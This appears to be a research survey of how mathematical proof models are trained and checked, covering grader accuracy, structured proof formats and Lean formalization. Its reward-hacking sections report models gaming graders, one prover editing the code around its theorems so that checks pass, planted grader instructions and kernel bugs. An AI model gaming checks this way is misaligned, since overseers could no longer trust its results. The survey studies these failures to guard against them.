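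For hard problems, the finished model also searches for a proof. It writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight analyses from its checks, preferably ones that report problems. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, which makes 512 proofs per round. The search ends after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks. Because the same model writes and checks the proofs, its checks may miss the kinds of errors it makes when writing.

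In November 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that this search had solved five of the six problems of IMO 2025 and four of the six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts marked the final proofs, so these results don't rely on the model's own verdicts. The proofs for the solved problems had all passed the 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real faults in its proofs. That is encouraging, but only four of the 24 problems were not fully solved, too few to estimate how often an invalid proof would pass.

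Another comparison in the paper is weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on 91 problems, but DeepSeek used its own grader to determine which proofs were correct. Of the three models, only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy that grader.

### Smaller and newer provers

*QED-Nano* trained a prover with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), compared with 685 billion in DeepSeekMath-V2. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems. The prover made 16 attempts at each problem, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, scored each attempt from 0 to 7.

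The team chose its grader by measuring how well it judged proofs relative to other attempts at the same problem, because overscoring every proof by the same amount doesn't affect this kind of training. On 438 human-graded solutions, GPT-OSS-20B had an average error of 1.21 points with a prompt that told it to follow the marking scheme strictly and 1.43 with a looser version.

Before the reinforcement learning, the prover learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. The table shows the prover's scores in percent. Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof tests, and IMO-AnswerBench tests final answers.

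| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4-billion-parameter model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With a harness that combines attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

Training on the grader's scores hardly changed the result on IMO-ProofBench but added nearly 12 points on ProofBench. The training used ProofBench's grading prompt and style of marking scheme, so the prover may partly have learned to write what that kind of grader scores highly. But its score for final answers also rose by 10 points, and a persuasive style can't raise that score because it depends on matching the correct answer. Some of the improvement probably came from shorter responses, because after the imitation stage the model often repeated itself until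 it reached the length limit.

Moshkov and colleagues used most of DeepSeek's reward design to train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra but dropped the self-assessment, leaving only the grader's score. They didn't train a version with the self-assessment for comparison, so their results don't show whether it helps. They trained on 9,597 problems that the original model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. If the attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, they get the same score and the prover has nothing to learn from.

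On 30 test problems, reinforcement learning raised the system's total score from 162 to 180 out of 210. The scores came from the same jury of three other companies' models that had labelled proofs for testing the system's graders. The gain is therefore unlikely to come only from tricks that work on the training grader.

### Do provers learn to fool proof graders?

A model is reward hacking when it earns more reward without getting better at the intended task. The most direct test for this in informal proofs comes from the *QED-Nano* team. A member with long experience of judging model-written proofs read solutions to 14 problems and compared the scores with Gemini 3 Pro's. The team found no clear evidence of reward hacking, though Gemini's scores were sometimes slightly too high.

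The largest disagreement was over a geometry problem from IMO 2025. Gemini scored a long coordinate proof a 7, and the evaluator scored it a 0. The proof used D for a point, then for the constant γ² + Δ², and later treated D² as equal to the same constant. It also skipped major calculations. The team didn't consider this deliberate hacking, because other models often tried similar approaches. But if a grader used in training accepts such proofs, the prover will still learn to write more of them.

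The evaluator also found that some marking schemes were too easy to satisfy. On the sixth problem of IMO 2025, the scheme awarded a point for restating the question in terms of permutations, which the evaluator thought too trivial to deserve credit. If one of 16 attempts earned that point and the others scored 0, training would encourage that attempt even though it had made almost no progress.

This inspection would have missed some forms of hacking. It compared a person's scores with Gemini's, but the prover had trained on scores from GPT-OSS-20B, and a trick that fools the smaller model may not fool Gemini. The sample was also small, and for one long calculation the evaluator trusted the model's verdict.

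Cheap graders can have biases that a prover might exploit. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried three inexpensive graders, including GPT-OSS-120B, and found them either too inaccurate or significantly biased in favour of certain models. A prover could raise its score by imitating whatever in those models' proofs earns the extra marks, though the experiment doesn't show that any prover has done so.

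A prover might also write instructions to the grader inside its proof. A grading prompt in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guards against this by telling the grader to treat such text as part of the work it is grading. The precaution is sensible, but it isn't evidence that provers do this.

### Reward hacking in other tasks

Stronger evidence of reward hacking comes from tasks other than informal proofs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a grader that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger models whether the answers met the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit.

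With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share was much lower, staying between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

Both graders made similar mistakes. In about a third of the cases where they wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of the criterion. In another third, the answer left out or only implied what they credited. Proof graders can make the same mistakes by giving full marks for an unproved lemma or supplying a missing step themselves.

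A more accurate grader can't fix a bad list of criteria. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges who used the list preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. Likewise, a proof can satisfy every item of a loose marking scheme and still be invalid.

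*VeriGate* (2026) found reward hacking on mathematics problems with known final answers. When a model trained on scores for its individual steps, those scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Using the step scores only when the answer checker gave the model nothing to learn from reduced this exploitation and brought the two measures closer together. But the problems were so hard that accuracy stayed near zero with every method.

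Even with exact checking, a model can cheat if the surrounding code is faulty. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) trained a model to write Lean proofs and checked that each one passed Lean and stated the right theorem. The model learned to cheat by editing the commands and definitions around the theorem. The developers wrote a program that inspects the structure of the code and resumed training from an earlier point, which largely suppressed the cheating.

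*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the kind of error a grader makes matters more than how often it errs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to trigger errors that follow a pattern. In one experiment the survey describes, the checker for an arithmetic task accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. Proof graders' errors are unlikely to be random, since graders tend to accept plausible arguments with a missing step. A prover could learn to write such arguments, although the pattern is much harder to find and reproduce than a single word.

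### What an expert sample can reveal

A training log can't show whether a rising reward reflects better proofs. Suppose that at the start of training the grader accepts 50% of proofs and 90% of those are valid, so 45% of all attempts are both valid and accepted. By the end, the grader accepts 80%. If 70% of those are valid, the share of attempts that are valid and accepted has risen to 56%, but if only 50% are valid, it has fallen to 40%. The log would look the same in both cases, because its only information about validity is the grader's verdicts.

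In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this result. No method that uses only the training record can determine whether a grader has accepted wrong answers, let alone which ones. Checking more often with the same grader doesn't help, because it adds no independent information about correctness.

Experts can supply that information by marking a random sample of proofs without seeing the grader's verdicts. In the example above, 100 accepted proofs from the end of training would usually be enough to tell 70% from 50%. A sample of rejected proofs would also help, because a prover might stop using a sound but unusual method if the grader keeps rejecting it. Using another model as the judge is cheaper, but it may miss the same errors as the grader, which happened with Nemotron's jury at IMO 2026.

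Moya and colleagues also tested whether such audits can correct training. Their small model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, though only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to steer training away from the errors, 95.2% of answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised this to 97.2%.

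This is a good result for partial audits, but conditions were favourable because a program could audit each answer instantly and perfectly. Experts need much longer to audit a proof, and they make mistakes. Other remedies in Gupta and Joshi's survey were less effective. In one experiment, training with a faulty checker alone stopped progress. Using a trusted checker at every tenth step only delayed progress, but preventing a complete collapse required using it at every second step. In another experiment, training a grader to resist known tricks prevented most of the damage, but a fresh search found new tricks that worked on it.

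### Can the grader stay ahead?

Shao and colleagues hope that spending more computation on checking harder proofs will keep the grader ahead of the prover. Their contest results show that this worked well enough to produce a strong prover, but a grader can also fall behind. Gupta and Joshi report that one grader's true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers became stronger. The grader had no reference answers, just as a proof grader has none for an open problem. The test took place outside reinforcement learning, which shows that stronger models make errors that are harder to see even when they haven't been trained to fool the grader.

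A grader that is too generous can still help a prover improve if it ranks proofs correctly. Moshkov and colleagues let their system keep working on the sixth problem of IMO 2026 after the contest. It produced a solution that its grader scored higher than the submitted one, but not high enough to accept. Independent mathematicians, who didn't have the official marking scheme, gave the new solution 4 points, while the submission had officially received 1. The grader had ranked the two correctly but overrated the submission. Correct ranking may be enough for training, which depends on comparisons between attempts, but not for certifying a proof.

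Another way to keep a grader from reinforcing its own mistakes is to train it on labels that come from outside it. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader of informal proofs on examples that have formal versions. The paper labels a proof correct only if the Lean version passes and a reviewing model confirms that the informal steps match it. The grader is then rewarded for judging the individual steps as well as the whole proof. A proof with an error that the grader always misses can still get the right label, provided the reviewing model notices when the informal and Lean versions differ. Prover–verifier games instead train the prover to write solutions that a weaker grader can check.

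## Proof formats designed to make checking easier

Authors can also help a grader by writing the proof so that errors are easier to see. Leslie Lamport's *How to Write a Proof* (1993) proposes breaking a proof into numbered steps arranged in levels. Each step states one fact, with a short proof below it that cites by number the assumptions and earlier steps it uses. A reader can follow the top level alone and read the proofs of only the steps that seem doubtful.

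### The square root of 2 in numbered steps

The usual proof that √2 is irrational takes three sentences:

> Suppose √2 = m/n in lowest terms. Then m² = 2n², so m is even, say m = 2k. Then n² = 2k², so n is even too, which is a contradiction.

In a format adapted from Lamport's, the proof that √2 is irrational assumes that (a) r is rational and (b) r² = 2, and must reach a contradiction. "Q.E.D." stands for the current level's goal.

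1. Choose integers m and n, with no common factor greater than 1, such that r = m/n.
   - 1.1. Choose integers p and q, with q ≠ 0, such that r = p/q. *Proof:* (a).
   - 1.2. Let g be the greatest common divisor of p and q, m = p/g and n = q/g. Then r = m/n. *Proof:* 1.1.
   - 1.3. No s > 1 divides both m and n. *Proof:* Otherwise sg would divide both p and q, but g is their greatest common divisor.
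   - 1.4. Q.E.D. *Proof:* 1.2 and 1.3.
2. 2 divides m.
   - 2.1. m² = 2n². *Proof:* 1 and (b).
   - 2.2. Q.E.D. *Proof:* 2.1 and the lemma that if 2 divides the square of an integer, it divides the integer.
3. 2 divides n.
   - 3.1. Choose an integer k such that m = 2k. *Proof:* 2.
   - 3.2. n² = 2k². *Proof:* 2.1 and 3.1.
   - 3.3. Q.E.D. *Proof:* 3.2 and the lemma.
4. Q.E.D. *Proof:* 2 and 3 contradict 1.

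The short version doesn't show that every fraction has a lowest form, and it doesn't mention the lemma, which is where the proof could go wrong. If we replace 2 with 4 and "is even" with "is divisible by 4", the same three sentences "prove" that √4 is irrational, although √4 = 2. The lemma is false for 4. In the numbered version, the author has to name the lemma, and a grader can test it separately.

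Numbered references also make small mistakes easy to spot. Lamport's own version of this proof justifies m² = 2n² by citing the fact that m and n have no common factor, when it should cite r = m/n and r² = 2.

*How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011) uses as its example Michael Spivak's textbook proof that a function with a positive derivative on an interval is increasing there. Spivak takes two points a < b in the interval and shows that f(b) > f(a), but never explains why this proves the theorem. Lamport's format requires every proof to end by deriving the statement it set out to prove, so the author would have to refer to the definition of an increasing function. Even so, Lamport's first numbered version applied the mean value theorem without checking that f is continuous, which the theorem requires. Lamport found this omission only by continuing to ask why each step was true.

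### Lamport's evidence about errors

Lamport supports the format with personal experience. While expanding a half-page proof from John Kelley's topology textbook for a class, Lamport realised it was wrong. About twenty years later, Lamport reread the proof several times without finding the error, then found it within minutes of starting to rewrite it in numbered steps. Lamport and Martín Abadi also rewrote the proofs in one of their papers and discovered serious mistakes in almost all of them, although the theorems were correct. In their next project, the method repeatedly showed that their conjectures were false.

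These cases show that careful rewriting finds errors that rereading misses, but they don't show how much the format itself helps. Nobody compared writing a structured proof with spending the same time on a detailed proof in ordinary prose. One mathematician who tried to find Kelley's error by writing a numbered proof missed it at first, and found it only while typing up the proof for Lamport. Lamport concluded that structured proofs make eliminating errors "possible, not inevitable".

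### Leron's levels and what students understood

In 1983 the mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed a format meant to help readers understand a proof. The proof begins with the main idea and leaves the details to lower levels. Between levels, the author can explain why the proof takes this approach.

One of Leron's examples proves that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 3. At the top level, Leron assumes that there are only finitely many such primes and postpones constructing a number M that has a prime factor of this form but is not divisible by any of them. A passage between levels explains the choice of M, which is 4 times the product of all these primes except 3, plus 3. The next level proves that M has both properties, using a lemma from the bottom level that products of numbers of the form 4k + 1 also have that form.

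In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested the format on this proof and on a calculus proof that x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x has no nonzero solution. They recruited 300 advanced mathematics students from 50 leading American departments for an online experiment. Each student read one proof, in either its ordinary form or Leron's, then answered questions without looking back at it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

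| Question | Calculus, ordinary | Calculus, Leron | Primes, ordinary | Primes, Leron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 63 | 76 | 67 | 74 |
| Use the idea in another problem | 61 | 53 | 45 | 38 |
| Identify how the proof justifies or uses a claim | 85 and 85 | 88 and 80 | 54 | 40 |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69 | 78 | 91 | 63 |

Only two of the nine differences that Fuller and colleagues tested were statistically significant. Leron's format helped students recognise a summary of the calculus proof, but it made them worse at applying the primes proof to an example. The first result is weak evidence because it only just reached significance and was one of nine comparisons.

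Interviews suggest why the format didn't help more. Five of six students complained that the proofs jumped around, as did nine of twelve in a pilot study. They had to go back to the top level to remember what a lower level was supposed to prove. All the students were new to the format, so practice might have helped. No student had to find an error, so the experiment can't show whether Leron's format helps graders.

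Rearranging a proof can remove a step. The ordinary version of the primes proof includes the fact that 2 does not divide M. The version in Leron's format goes straight from "no prime factor has the form 4k + 3" to "every prime factor has the form 4k + 1", which omits the case of 2. The conclusion still holds because M is odd, but a strict grader could call the omission a gap.

### Dependency graphs and blueprints

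The references in a numbered proof form a network called a dependency graph. In *ProofFlow* (2025), the nodes are the theorem's conditions, definitions, lemmas and conclusions, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. In the proof about √2, the lemma has arrows to steps 2 and 3, and each of those has an arrow to step 4. If the lemma were false, steps 2, 3 and 4 would lose their support, but step 1 would not. A circular argument appears as a loop.

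Projects that formalize long proofs use such graphs to divide the work. Their plan, called a blueprint, is written in ordinary mathematical language. It splits the proof into definitions and lemmas and records which already have Lean versions. Kevin Buzzard and Richard Taylor wrote one for Fermat's Last Theorem. A contributor can work on a single lemma knowing only its statement and the results it relies on. This depends on the statements staying fixed, because if someone weakens a lemma, every proof that uses it needs checking again.

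Models can write blueprints too. In *Goedel-Architect* (2026), one model writes the blueprint and another tries to prove each lemma in Lean. If the second model fails, it reports whether the lemma seems false or too hard to prove from the available results. The first model then corrects the statement or adds intermediate lemmas. Graders of informal proofs could use the same distinction when deciding whether a gap can be repaired.

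### Rewriting a proof before grading it

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to proofs that stay in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as a set of blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. The model then checks each block separately, assuming that the results that block cites are correct. Finally, it reviews all the reported errors to identify the ones that matter.

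One of their examples is a solution to the sixth problem of IMO 2024. The solution proves that a set S can't contain both d and −d, but later uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, a grader might not remember exactly what was proved earlier, but here both statements appear in the same block.

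Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with asking the same model to grade the original proof. They measured recall, the share of known errors that the grader found, and precision, the share of its reported errors that matched a known one. On the 200 competition solutions that Pandit and colleagues annotated, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps in eight runs, but the block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Its advantage in precision did not hold at every setting when the task was only to judge whether a whole proof was valid.

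The other tests used research mathematics. One covered 100 arXiv papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later acknowledged. The block method found more of these errors and raised fewer false alarms, but after eight runs both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors that the authors never mentioned.

For the third test, Barkallah and colleagues used 16 solutions from the second batch of First Proof, in which referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run, the block method had a recall of 0.66 and the ordinary method 0.54, a difference of only about three errors. Their precision was almost the same (0.77 and 0.76). GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which of the graders' objections matched it, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgement.

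The rewriting itself seems to help. On the competition solutions, a model that graded the rewritten proof in one call did better than one that graded the original, though not as well as the full method. It is unclear whether the benefit would be as large for a proof that is already well organised.

A grader that checks small steps can also reject valid proofs because it lacks context. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tested step-by-step grading on 21 proofs. An ordinary whole-proof grader already caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The step-by-step grader failed to confirm three valid proofs because they relied on properties that specialists in those fields take for granted.

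### Training a prover to be easy to check

Before models could write research proofs, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied how to train a model to write solutions that others could check, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They used school arithmetic problems with known answers, and first trained a model from the GPT-4 family for correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to judge each one judged more of them incorrectly.

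They then trained the prover against a much smaller model, the verifier. In its "helpful" role, the prover was rewarded more for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. In its "sneaky" role, it was rewarded more for convincing solutions with wrong answers. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on both kinds of solution, so that it learned to recognise earlier tricks. By the end, the prover solved more problems than it had before any of this training, and people judged its helpful solutions about as accurately as its original ones.

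However, the prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The method worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard for people to judge.

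Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating solving from explaining, and Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with small models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. One model solves the problem, and a second rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own solutions and 22.3% for those of a prover trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

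Kim and Lee's method would need a new test of faithfulness before it could be used for proofs. They count a rewritten solution as faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, so the second model could replace all the reasoning and still pass. Every attempt to prove a given statement has the same conclusion, so they would all pass this test. Barkallah and colleagues face a similar risk that the rewriting model will repair an error without mentioning it. They can have a model compare the two versions and restore the original content where they differ, but that model can also make mistakes.

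### What separate checks can miss

A proof can fail even when every step follows from its premises, for example if a definition is wrong. One First Proof submission in Barkallah and colleagues' test misdefined an object from an existing theory. A checker that accepts the definition as a premise could approve the steps that depend on it. Barkallah and colleagues therefore told their graders to look up definitions in outside sources.

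A proof can also leave out a case. In the IMO problem about the snail, a contestant could prove the easier case correctly and write that the other is similar. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to accept such a claim only after confirming that the earlier argument applies, and to mark a proof wrong if it missed a case. In Lamport's format, a final step shows that the cases cover every possibility, but the author can still treat that step as obvious and get it wrong.

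A proof may also establish the wrong result. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* describes failed proofs that correctly derive a conclusion other than the one the problem asked for. For the snail problem, a proof that three attempts are enough would be incomplete, even if all its lemmas were correct, unless it also showed that two are not enough. For the First Proof solutions, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that the theorem in the proof matches the original problem.

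More detail can make the important steps of a proof harder to find. One referee of a long numbered proof complained to Lamport that it did not "clearly distinguish the trivial manipulations from the nontrivial or surprising parts", and First Proof's referees had similar complaints about pedantic AI proofs. When a line of algebra and the main idea look equally important, referees can't easily go straight to the hardest steps. A second referee of Lamport's paper found the numbered format very helpful but also wanted a short description of the idea at the start of long proofs. Lamport agreed that such sketches would have helped, and recommends adding them at any level of a proof to point out the key steps.

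## Using formal proofs to test informal verdicts

Experts and models supply the verdicts in nearly every test of a grader, and both can miss the same errors. A formal proof is a more independent check. After a grader judges an informal proof, someone translates the theorem and proof into Lean, checks the translation with Lean, and compares the result with the grader's verdict.

Until recently the translation took too long. Thomas Hales's team needed about 20 work-years to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Models can now do the translation, which is called autoformalization. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its system had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

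### What success and failure show

Lean checks the proof the translator wrote, which may differ from the one the grader read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their informal proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that neither factor is negative. Both statements are wrong. At x = 0, the product is −1, but p(0) = 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A grader who rejected the informal proof would be right, but a simple comparison with the Lean result would count the rejection as a mistake.

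The translator can also replace a valid proof with a different one. In another of their examples, the theorem is that the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum when A is a symmetric matrix. The informal proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal. The model's Lean proof instead uses the fact that the sum equals Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, which is Σ aᵢⱼ² because A is symmetric. Lean's acceptance confirms the theorem but doesn't test the informal proof's change of basis.

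The same thing happens in research papers. OpenAI released Lean code with its 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's lemma is false, and the discrepancy doesn't threaten the main theorem, because the weaker version was enough for the Lean proof. But if a grader had objected to the lemma, Lean's acceptance of the main theorem would not show that the objection was wrong.

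Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translators misread ordinary proofs.

A translation can fail because the informal proof is invalid, because the library lacks the definitions it needs, or because the translator is too weak. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized all seven target theorems from two papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős. Aristotle, a commercial system from Harmonic, had failed on both papers after tens of hours, so treating its failure as a verdict on the proofs would have meant rejecting two sound papers.

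A failure is stronger evidence of an error if Lean proves the negation of a claim. If the theorem is false, a formal counterexample proves it, provided that the translation is faithful. If the theorem is true but its proof is invalid, Lean can refute only a particular step. In the polynomial example, it could refute the claimed factorization by evaluating both sides at x = 0.

The comparison also needs an informal proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and posted 17 million lines of Lean code for others to verify. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the Claude model's attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge did not release one, which left no informal proof to grade.

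### Why formalized proofs are a biased sample

Translators succeed more often with some proofs than with others, so the proofs that get through do not represent all the proofs a grader saw. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Type of proof | Proofs | Grader accepts | Lean version succeeds | Succeeds and grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, library covers the topic | 200 | 180 | 150 | 135 |
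| Valid, library lacks the topic | 200 | 120 | 10 | 6 |
| Invalid, translator can often repair it | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Invalid, translator can't repair it | 500 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 210 | 171 |

The grader's true positive rate is 300/400 = 75%, and its leniency rate is 160/600 ≈ 27%. Someone who looked only at the 210 successes and treated them all as valid would calculate a true positive rate of 171/210 ≈ 81% and find no wrong acceptances, although the grader accepted 160 invalid proofs.

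The grader accepted 289 of the 790 failures, but 159 of those 289 proofs are valid, so the 37% leniency rate obtained by treating every failure as invalid is unreliable. A fair estimate would require experts to examine a random sample of the failures and check whether the successful formal versions follow the original arguments.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) lists four questions to ask about Lean code. They matter most when a model wrote the code.

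**Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?** Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement is false, although it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 give 0 + 0 = 0, a counterexample. The statement needs the hypothesis that a, b and c are positive.

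Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because no proof exists. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Aristotle proved a weaker version of Erdős's Problem 124 than Erdős had intended, and according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), nobody noticed the misstatement until the system found a trivial proof.

Checking a statement can take a long time because its meaning depends on every definition it uses. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has over 100,000 definitions that people have checked, but it lacks many that researchers need. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups, relies on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions in an AI-written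 library.

Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups in that library. He considers the proof by Axiom's system the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had accidentally excluded a simple group, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. A definition that accidentally included extra groups might not make the theorem false, so a person still needs to read the definitions.

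Lean code released with a paper doesn't always cover the paper's main theorem. Around 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and the three it later withdrew did not. Of the 290 theorems with code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "Lean code available" might have assumed that it did.

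The code must compile, meaning that Lean processes the whole project without errors. This is hard to confirm for large projects. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claim about the project until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

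Lean code can compile without proving the theorem as stated. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add the desired result, or something that implies it, as an extra axiom. A Lean command lists the axioms a theorem's proof uses, so a reader can compare them with the standard ones.

A formal proof can legitimately use extra axioms. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) describe Theo, a system they built to formalize research papers. It usually treats theorems cited from earlier work as labelled axioms, much as a referee normally trusts them. The resulting proof shows that the paper's theorem holds if the cited theorems are true and Theo has stated them correctly.

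**Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?** The kernel makes Lean's final check of a proof, and it has had at least one bug that could let through an invalid proof. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) notes that models have found such bugs. Running the proof through several independently written kernels makes an exploit much less likely to succeed, because it would have to work on a bug in each of them.

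Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies these questions to the 26 Lean files of a website written by AI models. Six kernels accepted all the files. Under the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others now depended on an axiom that the site had said they didn't need. AI agents also compared the site's text with the code and found 13 sentences, since corrected, that claimed more than the files proved. The site is small and checked itself, but its most serious mistakes concerned the first question, which can't be settled by running a kernel.

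### Testing whether a statement is faithful

A Lean statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the informal statement it translates. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often models produce statements that compile but aren't faithful. Eight systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A system built on GPT-5.2, which could search the library and read Lean's error messages, produced 198 statements that compiled. Two model judges rejected 67 of these as unfaithful, and a majority of human reviewers confirmed 54 of the rejections. So at least 27% of the statements that compiled differed in meaning from the textbook versions.

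The error messages were part of the cause. They helped the system fix code that didn't compile, but nearly half of the extra statements that compiled failed the judges' test. The system had sometimes got code to compile in Lean by changing its meaning.

Newer models translate statements much more accurately. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54, but two other models reviewed those more closely and classified only four as translation errors. Most of the other rejections were GPT-5.2's mistakes. So the judges now need checking too, and the older error rates overstate how often current models mistranslate textbook statements.

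Research statements are harder to formalize correctly, even for people. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people had formalized by hand and reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited them, and the team confirmed mistakes in 11, or 22%. Contributors to FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements, had merged 511 corrections for misformalization by October 2026.

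One way to find such mistakes is back-translation, in which a model turns the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and a judge compares the result with the original. *AIProver* (2026) explains that models translate from Lean more reliably than into it because the Lean version spells out every assumption. An informal theorem may leave some assumptions for the reader to supply, and the translator can guess wrong without any warning. Theo removes comments from the code before back-translation, because a comment may describe what the author meant to write rather than what the code says. It also has two different models compare the code directly with the original.

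Another method tests whether two Lean versions of a theorem are equivalent by having a program try to prove each from the other. Each proof must use the starting statement, since otherwise any two theorems that Lean could prove separately would count as equivalent. Zhang and colleagues applied this test to 183 pairs of translations. In each pair, an expert had confirmed one version as faithful and the judges had accepted the other. The program proved 113 pairs equivalent, including 67 of the 137 that differed in form. It ran out of attempts on the other 70, which may also be equivalent. The test gives strong evidence when it succeeds, but it requires a trusted Lean version to compare with.

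*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adds two mechanical checks to direct comparison and back-translation. A numerical check evaluates the statement at sample points. A vacuity check looks for theorems that hold for an empty reason, such as contradictory assumptions, by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary statement and testing whether the proof still works. The table compares the combined method with a single judgement by GPT-5.5.

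| Statements | Combined, wrong among accepted | Combined, correct ones flagged | GPT-5.5, wrong among accepted | GPT-5.5, correct ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 45.1% | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' set | 1.9% | 38.4% | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet, undergraduate problems | 9.2% | 14.7% | 14.8% | 8.0% |

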